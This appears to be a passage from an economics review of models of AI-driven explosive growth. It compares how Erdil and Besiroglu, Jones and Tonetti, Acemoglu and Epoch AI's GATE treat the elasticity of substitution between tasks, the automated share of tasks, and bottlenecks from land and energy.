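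Wear and tear is a bigger problem than the reviews suggest. They treat it as negligible in the main case and say that if 30 per cent of the capital stock wore out each year, the savings rate would have to double to 40 per cent to keep growth the same. That is correct, but if the savings rate stayed at 20 per cent, growth would fall to zero. GATE also assumes that 30 per cent of AI chips wear out each year.

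Slow construction lowers growth further. If investment responds to saving with an average lag of about three years, a growth rate of 30 per cent falls to about 19 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu regard this reduction as small compared with the uncertainty about costs, and the table supports this view.

Erdil and Besiroglu take one objection to this argument more seriously. Doubling the population may double output without making anyone richer, because twice as many people consume it. AI workers consume nothing that the statistics would count, so the human population would have to absorb all the extra output, and without new products it might not want that much more of the old ones. They answer that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people in their country would multiply output by orders of magnitude without new technology. This is a fair reply for roughly the first tenfold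 increase in output, but it assumes that AI can supply what rich people buy, which includes other people's time and land in good places.

The first two arguments assume AI that can take over human labour in general, and neither uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks. The second sets σ between labour and other capital to 1, but this choice matters little because investment can expand both in proportion.

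### Automating nine-tenths of tasks

Only the third argument allows for tasks that AI cannot do. Erdil and Besiroglu use the task model from the first section, in which output can rise only to a ceiling, even with unlimited machine input on the automated tasks. With a non-automated share (f) of 10 per cent and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. They consider this enough for explosive growth unless the rise takes much longer than a decade.

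Erdil and Besiroglu get their headline figure, a hundredfold rise in output, by assuming that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If the workers stay where they are, output rises only tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu give the formula for this case too, in a later discussion of services that customers want a person to provide.

They write that only a ρ below about −2 would block massive gains, and that such values are perhaps outside the plausible range. Their range, −1.2 to −0.14, comes from a meta-analysis of substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. We can use the ceiling formulas to check where the gains disappear. In the table, the years in brackets are how long output could grow by 30 per cent a year before reaching the ceiling.

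| ρ | σ | f | Output multiple if workers move | Output multiple if workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 10% | 100 (18 years) | 10 (9 years) |
| −1 | 0.5 | 25% | 16 (11 years) | 4 (5 years) |
| −2 | 0.33 | 10% | 32 (13 years) | 3.2 (4 years) |
| −2 | 0.33 | 25% | 8 (8 years) | 2 (3 years) |
| −5 | 0.17 | 10% | 16 (11 years) | 1.6 (2 years) |
| −5 | 0.17 | 25% | 5.3 (6 years) | 1.3 (1 year) |

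If workers move to the remaining tasks, output still rises 32-fold at ρ = −2 when people do a tenth of tasks, so −2 is not a meaningful cutoff. Even if tasks are perfect complements, ten times as many people on each remaining task would produce ten times as much, so the gain is at least tenfold for any value of ρ. If workers stay where they are, −2 is a reasonable cutoff, because the gain is then only about threefold and shrinks towards nothing as ρ falls further.

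Erdil and Besiroglu are inconsistent about this value. When they discuss AI that is too unreliable to work unsupervised, they say that a quarter of tasks left to people and a σ of one-third could well block explosive growth. When they discuss customers who prefer human service, they use the same two numbers, get an eightfold rise, and call it enough for explosive growth if it happens within a decade. The ceiling formula gives an eightfold rise in both cases, but whether that counts as explosive depends on how long the rise takes, which the formula does not include.

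They list three weaknesses of the argument:

- Machine input is not unlimited. If AI adds only nine times the existing input on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. By their estimate, all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.
- Nobody knows the non-automated share. They see no reason within this argument why it should be below 25 per cent.
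- The rise could be spread over so many years that growth never reaches 30 per cent.

The first weakness would shrink if chip production kept doubling every ten months, its recent pace, because capacity would then grow a hundredfold in five and a half years. The second weakness is harder to fix, because the main reason to expect a small non-automated share is that AI workers will be cheap, which is the premise of the second argument. If that premise fails, there is less reason to expect much from partial automation either. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this and advise against relying on the third argument where the first two don't hold.

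### Land, energy and the pace of automation

Much of the review deals with objections, and the most serious ones concern inputs other than labour and the time automation would take.

Land and energy must limit output eventually. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. Even if output needed land in fixed proportion, it could rise almost a hundredfold, enough for about sixteen years of 30 per cent growth. The land estimate treats all habitable land as available for building, including farmland and forest, so it is closer to a physical limit than to what a society would choose.

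They also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when extra output stopped producing extra people. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 per cent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold, though with only one past event to go on, that figure is little better than a guess. They settle on a lower figure, partly because building AI workers could raise growth for a while even if a bottleneck came later.

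China is the best precedent for the growth of physical capital. Its output grew by around 10 per cent a year for long periods and by 15 per cent at its fastest. Explosive growth would require 30 per cent a year, twice China's fastest rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu find slow automation one of the most compelling objections to explosive growth. If output rose 10,000-fold at a steady rate over 80 years, it would grow only 12 per cent a year. Physical work is the most obvious possible source of a long delay. But they know of no detailed study that estimates a gap of more than about ten orders of magnitude in training compute between AI that noticeably affects the economy and AI that can do everything, and they think closing that gap would plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most. Over 40 years, the same rise in output would mean growth of about 26 per cent a year, still below the threshold for explosive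 growth.

Their stronger reply is that most of the gains would come near the end, as in the first section's twenty-year example. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of the original tasks each year for a century, with σ at 0.5, mobile workers and plentiful machines. By the same formula, growth from automation starts at 2 per cent a year and passes 30 per cent only when fewer than 8 per cent of tasks remain, in the last eight years or so. In this model, a low σ therefore delays explosive growth but doesn't prevent it, provided the last tasks are eventually automated. If a few never are, the economy misses the largest gains.

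Erdil and Besiroglu suggest a share of 5 to 10 per cent and a σ of 0.7 for tasks that customers want people to do, and infer that output would rise by three to four orders of magnitude. They give no evidence for either number. If workers could not move, output would rise by two to three orders of magnitude with the same values. Both results also assume unlimited machines, but by their own estimates land would run short well before output rose a thousandfold.

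### Roughly even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (a probability between 33 and 66 per cent on their scale) if AI becomes able to do most or all tasks. They call any probability below 20 per cent unreasonably low. The figures in Davidson's appendix come to 60 per cent under a similar condition.

A 50 per cent chance of explosive growth is higher than their ratings of the separate objections suggest. They rate five of the nine objections (regulation, fixed inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI and faulty statistics) as "unlikely" to block explosive growth, meaning a 10 to 33 per cent chance each. They rate the other four as "very unlikely", or 1 to 10 per cent. If the objections were independent and each had the probability at the middle of its range, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be about 24 per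 cent.

Erdil and Besiroglu reject that calculation because the objections have common causes. If intelligence is very good at getting around obstacles, it will probably get around most of them. Several objections also depend on people still doing some tasks, so they all weaken as σ rises. This correlation raises the chance that every objection fails. The size of the increase depends on the strength of the correlation, which they do not estimate.

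## Why do some economists' calibrations show little or slow acceleration?

The models discussed so far assume their automation paths. Jones and Tonetti instead estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950 and project the same process forward. In their main case, growth takes more than half a century to rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gets a small estimate from a simpler calculation, multiplying a small share of tasks by a modest saving on each.

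### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti's accounts cover American private business from 1950 to 2023 and agriculture from 1950 to 2021. They also cover four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers and electronics, motor vehicles, retail trade, and publishing, which includes software.

In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine once the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. This gives a simple formula for total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain:

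TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead.

The lead is how much faster productivity grows on tasks that machines do than on tasks that people do. The baseline is people's own improvement plus any general gains.

To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast automation had progressed. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. In the resulting estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Machines took on an average of 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

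With σ at 0.3, that pace of automation should have raised labour's effectiveness by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 per cent, a year, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. It actually rose by 2.3 per cent, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1 per cent. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital earned 35 per cent of income, so machines' lead is 3.6 percentage points. In the other sectors it ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

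These figures are minimums if newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard.

They also estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its TFP growth, because the tasks left to people would have held everything else back.

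Jones and Tonetti tested these results with other values of σ and with automation at half the estimated pace. The table combines the tests from the January and March 2026 versions of their paper.

| Setting | Machines' lead in private business (points a year) | Machines' lead in the other five sectors | TFP growth lost in private business without automation after 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 3.7 | 45% |
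| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 to 6.9 | 57% |
| σ = 0.25 | 2.8 | 2.4 to 7.1 | 79% |
| σ = 0.3 (March) | 3.6 | 3.2 to 9.5 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 (January) | 6.2 | 4.9 to 14.1 | 134% |
| σ = 0.75 | 15.8 | 11.8 to 34.7 | 284% |
| σ = 0.5, automation half as fast | 1.2 | 0.6 to 3.7 | 45% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | −1.0 to 2.2 | Not reported |

A loss above 100 per cent means productivity would have fallen. The last row is the most worrying, because machines' lead in private business almost disappears if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT estimates the weak link in their results and plan to repeat the exercise many times.

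At σ = 0.75, the baseline for private business is −4.3 per cent a year, which would mean that people were rapidly getting worse at their jobs or that the economy was using its resources less and less efficiently. This is a reason to reject a high σ only if the estimated automation rate is right, because the accounting depends mainly on the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. A σ of 0.65 with automation at half the estimated rate would fit the history about as well as a σ of 0.3 with automation at the full rate.

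### The forward model

In the second half of the paper, the economy spends a fixed share of output on research. New ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. Machines become cheaper than workers at more tasks, output rises, and the extra output funds more research. Research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, so the same automation path and σ apply to producing both goods and ideas.

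Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 in January because that value is common in models of tasks. In March they lowered it to 0.3, the average in a meta-analysis of substitution between capital and labour. The other recent estimates they cite range from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat all these estimates as upper limits on σ because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

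They add that computers' share of American income fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, although computing power became far cheaper and more plentiful. The share would fall with any σ below 1, so this evidence doesn't help to choose between 0.3 and 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti set φ, the parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find, to −2, as Davidson does. They assume that the economy invests 20 per cent of output and that its population grows by 1 per cent a year. They also assume that people get 0.5 per cent better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose "via introspection" to fit the low baseline in the accounts.

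The March version has two calibrations. The first assumes that AI continues the historical trend in private business, with machines' lead at 3.6 percentage points a year and machines initially taking over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, which raises the lead to 9.5 points and the initial automation rate to about 4 per cent. In both, automation then speeds up as ideas accumulate.

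### Three sets of projections

Commentators most often quote the figures from the January version, in which output per person is 4 per cent above trend by 2040 and 19 per cent above it by 2060. There are two later sets of figures, the newest in slides that Charles Jones presented in May 2026. All the figures here are for the calibration that continues past patterns.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
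|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | Not stated |
| Trend growth per person | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Output above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Output above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Income per person in 2060, as a multiple of 2020 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The gain over trend is smaller in the later versions, but the trend is higher, so people end up richer. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives a σ of 0.2 for a newer version of the paper. The slides from May might already use that value, since they report the same peak figure for the faster calibration as the blog post. If so, lowering σ again did not slow the projection, presumably because Jones and Tonetti refit the other settings to the same history each time.

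Each projection has three variants: machines eventually do every task, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever. Growth explodes in the first variant, while in the third it eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. But with the historical calibration, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, describes the result as explosive growth with a 75-year delay.

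The computer calibration shows much more acceleration. In the May slides, growth starts at 4.7 per cent, passes 7 per cent in 2030 and reaches 13 per cent in 2040. Output is 3.2 times its trend level in 2040 and 23.5 times in 2050, which implies average growth of about 22 per cent a year during the 2040s. Growth would pass the explosive threshold late in the decade. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

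The simulation starts in 2020, but American output per person has since grown far more slowly than 4.7 per cent a year. The dates in this calibration therefore indicate how long an acceleration takes once it begins, not when it will happen.

### Why the gains are small at first

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would have the same ceiling as in the first section's case of workers who stay in their tasks, except that f is now the other tasks' share of output. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinite software would raise output by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3.

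If half of all labour income pays for cognitive work, that work accounts for roughly a third of output. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 19 per cent if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, by 50 per cent if it is 0.5, and by more than 200 per cent if it is 0.75.

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post about the journal version of Jones's essay, also reports a 19 per cent gain, but from replacing half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

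If the displaced workers all moved to the other half of human work and doubled the labour there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 per cent rather than 19. Some of them would surely find other work over the decades the projections cover, so 19 per cent underestimates the long-run effect. The forward model does let workers move, so its slow acceleration doesn't depend on assuming that they stay where they are.

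### Raising σ or the pace of automation

Jones and Tonetti publish no forward simulation in which only σ changes, but their equations show which way the result would go. The important quantity is Φ, the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 per cent. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating.

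In the January version, Φ is 1.40, so growth eventually explodes even if some human tasks always remain, as long as their share keeps shrinking towards zero. In the March version, Φ is 0.95 for the historical calibration, and growth under the same assumptions levels off at 19 per cent a year. That long-run rate is sensitive to Φ, and would be 32 per cent if Φ were 0.97 and 9 per cent if it were 0.9. For the computer calibration, Φ is 2.06.

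A rough formula in the March version connects Φ to the historical data:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + automation rate/(1 − σ))/3,

with the automation rate in per cent a year. It gives the following values:

| σ | Φ with 1.7% of remaining tasks automated a year | Φ with 4% automated a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

Raising σ to 0.7 therefore increases Φ by as much as switching from the record of private business to that of the computer industry. Growth would still take longer to explode, because it would start from a lower rate. Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb is that income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth) years. If Φ is 2.06, that is 47 years when growth starts at 2 per cent and 23 years when it starts at 4.2 per cent. The 23-year estimate is too short, since the full computer simulation takes about 40 years.

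The January version includes another test, in which AI permanently raises research productivity by 25 per cent. Output is then 22 per cent above trend by 2040, instead of 4 per cent, and 73 per cent above it by 2060. Growth reaches 7.3 per cent by 2100. This modest change has a large effect because, in that calibration, a 1 per cent increase in ideas makes machines more than 6 per cent more productive. Jones and Tonetti describe the 25 per cent as somewhat arbitrary, and the March version replaces this test with the computer calibration. The test shows that the small gain by 2040 is not robust even within their own model.

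### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, asks a narrower question, which is how much AI will add to American productivity in ten years by making existing tasks cheaper. The answer uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that makes the calculation very short:

gain in TFP = share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks.

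According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu starts from a 2023 study that found about 20 per cent of American job tasks exposed to AI. Automating many of those tasks would cost more than it saved, and MIT Sloan puts the share that AI could profitably do within ten years at about 5 per cent. The working-paper version, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, puts the TFP gain over the decade at no more than 0.66 per cent, which implies an average cost saving of 13 or 14 per cent on those tasks. MIT puts the GDP gain at 1.1 to 1.6 per cent.

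The elasticity of substitution, σ, barely affects this result. When a task becomes a little cheaper, the first effect is that the economy saves that much on the amount it already buys. Substitution matters only for the further adjustment, as buyers shift towards the cheaper task, and that adjustment is tiny when both the share and the saving are small. The table shows the rise in output if freed workers and machines move to other tasks:

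| Affected share of output | Cost saving | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.65% | 0.68% | 0.70% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| 40% | 99% | 66% | 144% | 531% |

With Acemoglu's inputs, switching from perfect complements to Cobb-Douglas adds 0.05 percentage points over ten years. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) matters much only when AI makes a large part of the economy's work almost free.

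Acemoglu lowered his maximum only slightly, from 0.71 per cent in an April 2024 draft (quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024) to 0.66 per cent in the later working paper. He argues that even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while harder tasks depend more on context and have no clear measure of success to learn from.

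The task share now looks much too low. It is based on a 2023 judgement of what AI could help with, and on costs at about that time. In the May 2026 slides, Jones reports that Claude Opus 4.5 outperforms every human on a two-hour coding exam set by its developer, Anthropic. AI that can finish a whole piece of work saves more per task than AI that helps a person do it slightly faster, so the estimated saving per task needs raising as well.

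The estimated effect can be small even when AI affects a larger share of the economy. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40 per cent of GDP but would raise output by only 1.5 per cent by 2035. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Acemoglu's method can also produce much larger estimates with different data. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices, calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure.

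Even a generous update would fall far short of explosive growth. If AI halved the cost of 40 per cent of the economy's work within a decade, the table's middle row implies 2 to 3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Faster growth would require AI to make most work very cheap or speed up innovation. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, objects that Acemoglu sets aside faster innovation in a single sentence, although greater use of computing in research could double productivity growth. The objection is fair, given the broad title of Acemoglu's paper, but it does not show that the cost-saving estimate is wrong.

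### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Jones starts the case for extrapolation from the fact that the American economy has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without permanently raising the rate, even though many of them automated part of research. Jones accepts that AI may simply be the next invention needed to keep growth at 2 per cent, though he regards this as the pessimistic view.

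The strongest reply is that each of those technologies took over particular tasks, whereas AI may soon be able to do most tasks. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show the effect. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 per cent by 2040.

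Bayesian Investor also claims that Jones's model would produce such growth if it used these assumptions. A rough calculation supports this, provided that machines improve quickly. The calculation assumes that machines can do everything from 2030, which makes output proportional to effective capital, and that the economy invests 20 per cent of output. Output starts at 0.4 per unit of capital, as in Jones and Tonetti's calibration. If machines improve by 10 per cent a year, growth starts at about 13 per cent and passes 30 per cent around 2040. If they improve by only 4 per cent a year, as in the historical calibration, growth in 2040 is about 11 per cent. The disagreement is therefore about how fast machines improve as well as when robots arrive.

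Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, asks for changes to the model itself. The model has a single stock of ideas, so firms can't direct research at the tasks that hold output back, and it treats AI that improves AI like any other invention. AI might also make research easier by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If that raised φ from −2 to −1, with everything else in the March version unchanged, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for growth to explode eventually.

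Coey would also add digital workers as a separate input. That would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely on any task the machines can do, and the result would still depend on how many tasks that is. A more promising suggestion is that AI may help people with the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. If people improved by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 0.5, the rough formula would give a Φ of about 1.3.

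Jones and Tonetti answer the general objection with their computer calibration, which they call a break with the past. They regard it and the historical calibration as two extremes, and expect reality to be a mixture of them. But the break is limited, because the computer calibration still takes its speed of automation from an existing industry. At 4 per cent a year, the human share of tasks takes 17 years to halve, although the pace picks up later. Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario reaches full automation in five years.

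Jones also argues that capable technology spreads slowly. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a successful US government competition in 2005. Self-driving is a good example of slow adoption because it combines software with physical work and public safety, but it is less informative about AI that runs on existing computers and can learn many jobs at once.

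Not all economists who take bottlenecks seriously expect them to last. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes AI that can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates every task that is essential for growth. People may still do other work, but that work doesn't limit growth, so output grows with computing power. The paper concerns the long run, so it conflicts more with the variant where people keep 3 per cent of essential tasks forever than with Jones and Tonetti's historical path.

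Better forecasts of AI's abilities might not settle the dispute. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how quickly AI will progress.

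## Do σ and the automated share mean the same thing in each model?

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, Korinek and Suh use 0.5, and GATE's default is about 0.61. σ measures substitution between different things in each model, so these values are not three estimates of one quantity. The automated share also differs in meaning, because the machines that count toward it vary by model.

### What σ connects

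In *GATE*, σ measures how easily one labour task can substitute for another. People and digital workers do these tasks, while ordinary capital, such as buildings and tractors, enters the production function separately. The elasticity of substitution between ordinary capital and labour is 1, whatever value of ρ the user picks.

Korinek and Suh's model has no separate capital of this kind. Its capital stock consists of the machines that do automated tasks, so the same σ measures substitution between tasks and, as long as labour is scarce and the automated share stays the same, substitution between capital and labour.

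If no more tasks are automated but capital keeps growing, output in Korinek and Suh's model can rise by at most 52 per cent from their starting values, because people still have to do 39 per cent of the tasks. In GATE, 3.3 times as much ordinary capital, such as factories, gives the same increase, and adding more can raise output without limit. Lowering σ in GATE makes extra AI chips less useful but does not change the percentage gain from extra ordinary capital.

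σ plays almost the same role in Jones and Tonetti's model as in Korinek and Suh's. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, tasks are complements, and all capital works on tasks. However, firms in Jones and Tonetti's model automate more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour equals σ only if the set of automated tasks stays fixed. Otherwise, the elasticity is higher.

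Some of the models in Davidson's 2021 report have no tasks, and a single σ measures how easily capital as a whole substitutes for labour as a whole. These models represent better AI as a rise in σ from below 1 to above it, whereas the task models hold σ constant and raise the automated share. An economy with a σ above 1 in Davidson's report can therefore resemble a fully automated economy in Korinek and Suh's model, where σ is still 0.5.

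Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately leave open what inputs their tasks use. Their headline result, a hundredfold rise in output when people do a tenth of the tasks and ρ is −1, holds if the tasks cover all production. If they cover only labour, as in GATE, output rises only about 20-fold until ordinary capital catches up.

| Model | What σ connects | Elasticity between ordinary capital and labour | Value of σ | Automated share today |
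|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES models in Davidson's 2021 report | Capital and labour | σ | No single value | Not used |
| *GATE* | Labour tasks | 1 | 0.61 | 10% |
| Korinek and Suh | All tasks | σ, while labour is scarce and the automated share is fixed | 0.5 | 61% |
| Jones and Tonetti | All tasks | Above σ, because firms can automate more tasks | 0.3 | 81% in 2023 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Tasks with unspecified inputs | Not specified | 0.45 to 0.87 | Not specified |

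### The meta-analysis behind GATE's value

Like Erdil and Besiroglu, GATE takes its values for σ from *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020). That paper collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. It used meta-regression, which treats each published estimate as one observation, to find which features of the studies explain why the estimates differ. The most important feature was how a study modelled technical change.

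They estimate a long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87 for the American economy as a whole. Most estimates for single industries do not differ significantly from the economy-wide estimate. But the range depends on the sample and method. In a 2016 working paper, *The Elasticity of Factor Substitution Between Capital and Labor*, the same three economists used 738 estimates from 41 studies and arrived at 0.6 to 0.7.

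To get a single default for *GATE*, Epoch AI converted both ends of the 0.45 to 0.87 range for σ into values of ρ, −1.22 and −0.15, and averaged them. The average is −0.69, but the documentation gives −0.65, which is also the value the model uses. Averaging the two values of σ instead would have given 0.66, or a ρ of −0.52. Averaging ρ gives more weight to the low end of the range because ρ falls faster as σ approaches zero.

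The next table shows what each choice would mean in GATE if AI could do 90 per cent of tasks, digital workers were unlimited, people could change tasks and ordinary capital had not yet grown.

| Choice | ρ | σ | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | −1.22 | 0.45 | 15-fold |
| Correct average of ρ | −0.69 | 0.59 | 40-fold |
| GATE's default | −0.65 | 0.61 | 45-fold |
| Midpoint of σ | −0.52 | 0.66 | 82-fold |
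| High end of the range | −0.15 | 0.87 | 100,000-fold |

The width of the range matters far more than the arithmetic error, which has little effect, or the choice of average, which changes the result only by a factor of two. GATE's users cannot explore the whole range, because the highest ρ they can choose is −0.2. Epoch AI says it set this limit to keep tasks complementary, but they would still be complements at −0.15.

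A more serious problem is that GATE combines ordinary capital with labour using a Cobb-Douglas function, which Knoblach and colleagues reject throughout their meta-analysis. GATE applies the estimate to tasks, which the underlying studies did not measure, but sets the elasticity between capital and labour, which they did measure, to one.

Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 comes from a different meta-analysis, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, which collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average estimate was 0.9. It fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias, for the use of differences between countries, and for studies that left out the equation describing how much capital firms choose to use. The corrected figure is below GATE's entire range.

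### Why tasks may differ from capital and labour

The estimated elasticity of substitution between capital and labour can be much higher than the elasticity between tasks, even if the task model is correct. Suppose σ between tasks is 0.3, machines do 60 per cent of tasks, and wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital. If firms automate nothing new, they use about 3 per cent more capital per worker. If they also raise the automated share to 61 per cent, capital per worker rises by about 7 per cent. In that second case, an economist who saw only total capital, total labour and their prices would calculate an elasticity of 0.74.

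This is why Jones and Tonetti treat estimates for capital and labour as upper limits on σ. How far the estimates exceed σ probably depends on the method. In a task model, automation has the same effect as technical change that makes labour more productive and capital less productive. A study that allows for such change may therefore remove part of the effect of automation from its estimate, while a study that doesn't will include it. That may be one reason the treatment of technical change explains so much of the disagreement in the literature.

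The upper limit applies to models in which all capital does tasks. It does not apply to GATE, where σ describes substitution between two kinds of labour, such as a nurse's paperwork and the same nurse's bedside work. How easily a hospital can replace nurses with equipment is weak evidence of how easily more paperwork can make up for less bedside care, so the true value of σ for GATE could be higher or lower than 0.61.

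Even for capital and labour, an average elasticity for the whole economy may be a poor guide to AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that "capital" in such estimates covers too many kinds of equipment to be informative about AI. The elasticity for the whole economy can also differ a lot from that within a firm or industry.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, tries to avoid the first problem by giving AI its own elasticity, σ, which measures substitution between AI and workers in formal jobs. Physical capital enters through an outer Cobb-Douglas function, as in GATE. But the paper acknowledges that the estimates it cites are for traditional capital, and AI is harder to separate from other machines in the available data than in a model.

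### Recent papers still disagree about σ

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, also starts from the meta-analysis by Knoblach and colleagues but uses the middle of the range for σ, 0.66. The paper calculates how productive AI would have to become before the American government could fund payments worth 11 per cent of GDP from part of the income from AI. The threshold is 5.6 times today's productivity on automatable tasks, and it varies only between 4.9 and 6.4 across the whole range of σ.

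That small variation is not evidence that σ matters little for growth. In Nayebi's production function, better AI increases the weight of automated tasks rather than the amount of work machines do. Because tasks are complements, giving automated tasks more weight without adding capital lowers output. The model can still describe how income shifts towards the owners of capital, but it is a poor guide to how much AI would add to production.

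*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) studies whether rapid AI adoption could cause a financial crisis by reducing wages and spending. It sets σ between tasks to 1 and tests values from 0.5 to 2. Chen cites estimates of 0.8 to 1.5 for automation technologies, and suggests that generative AI may be at the higher end if it replaces cognitive work more easily than earlier machines did. This mixes up two kinds of substitution, because AI that replaces people more easily within a task raises the automated share but does not make one task a better replacement for another.

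*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (November 2026) also sets σ to 1 in its main model, where every task receives an equal share of spending. An appendix allows other values of σ.

If some tasks still need people, output has a ceiling when σ is 0.66 but not when σ is 1.

### What counts as automated at the start

GATE starts with 10 per cent of tasks automated, and Korinek and Suh start with 61 per cent. Most of this gap comes from how the models define an automated task. A tractor is ordinary capital in GATE, so its work is not a labour task and does not add to the automated share. In Korinek and Suh's model, all capital, including tractors and looms, does automated tasks.

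We can put the two numbers on roughly the same scale by treating ordinary capital's 35 per cent share of production in GATE as tasks that machines already do. Labour tasks make up the other 65 per cent, and AI can do a tenth of those. The combined share is then about 42 per cent, which is much closer to 61 per cent.

Epoch AI gives two sources for the 10 per cent figure in *GATE*. The first is computing's share of gross world product, which rose from zero to 0.1 per cent by the 2000s. Under the model's production function and its estimates of how much computing each task needs, that share implies that computers could do about 10 per cent of tasks. This evidence is loose. A footnote puts chip sales at 0.4 per cent of world output in 2005, and Jones and Tonetti put computers' share of income in American private business at about 4 per cent in 2000. The three figures measure different things,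 but the largest is 40 times the smallest.

The second source is a 2019 study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which, according to Epoch AI, found a net change of about 10 per cent in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. But this is a change over thirty years, whereas GATE requires the level at the start of 2025. The figure leaves out tasks that machines took over before 1987, and because it is net, new tasks for people offset some of the later automation. Epoch AI says we can't observe the starting share directly.

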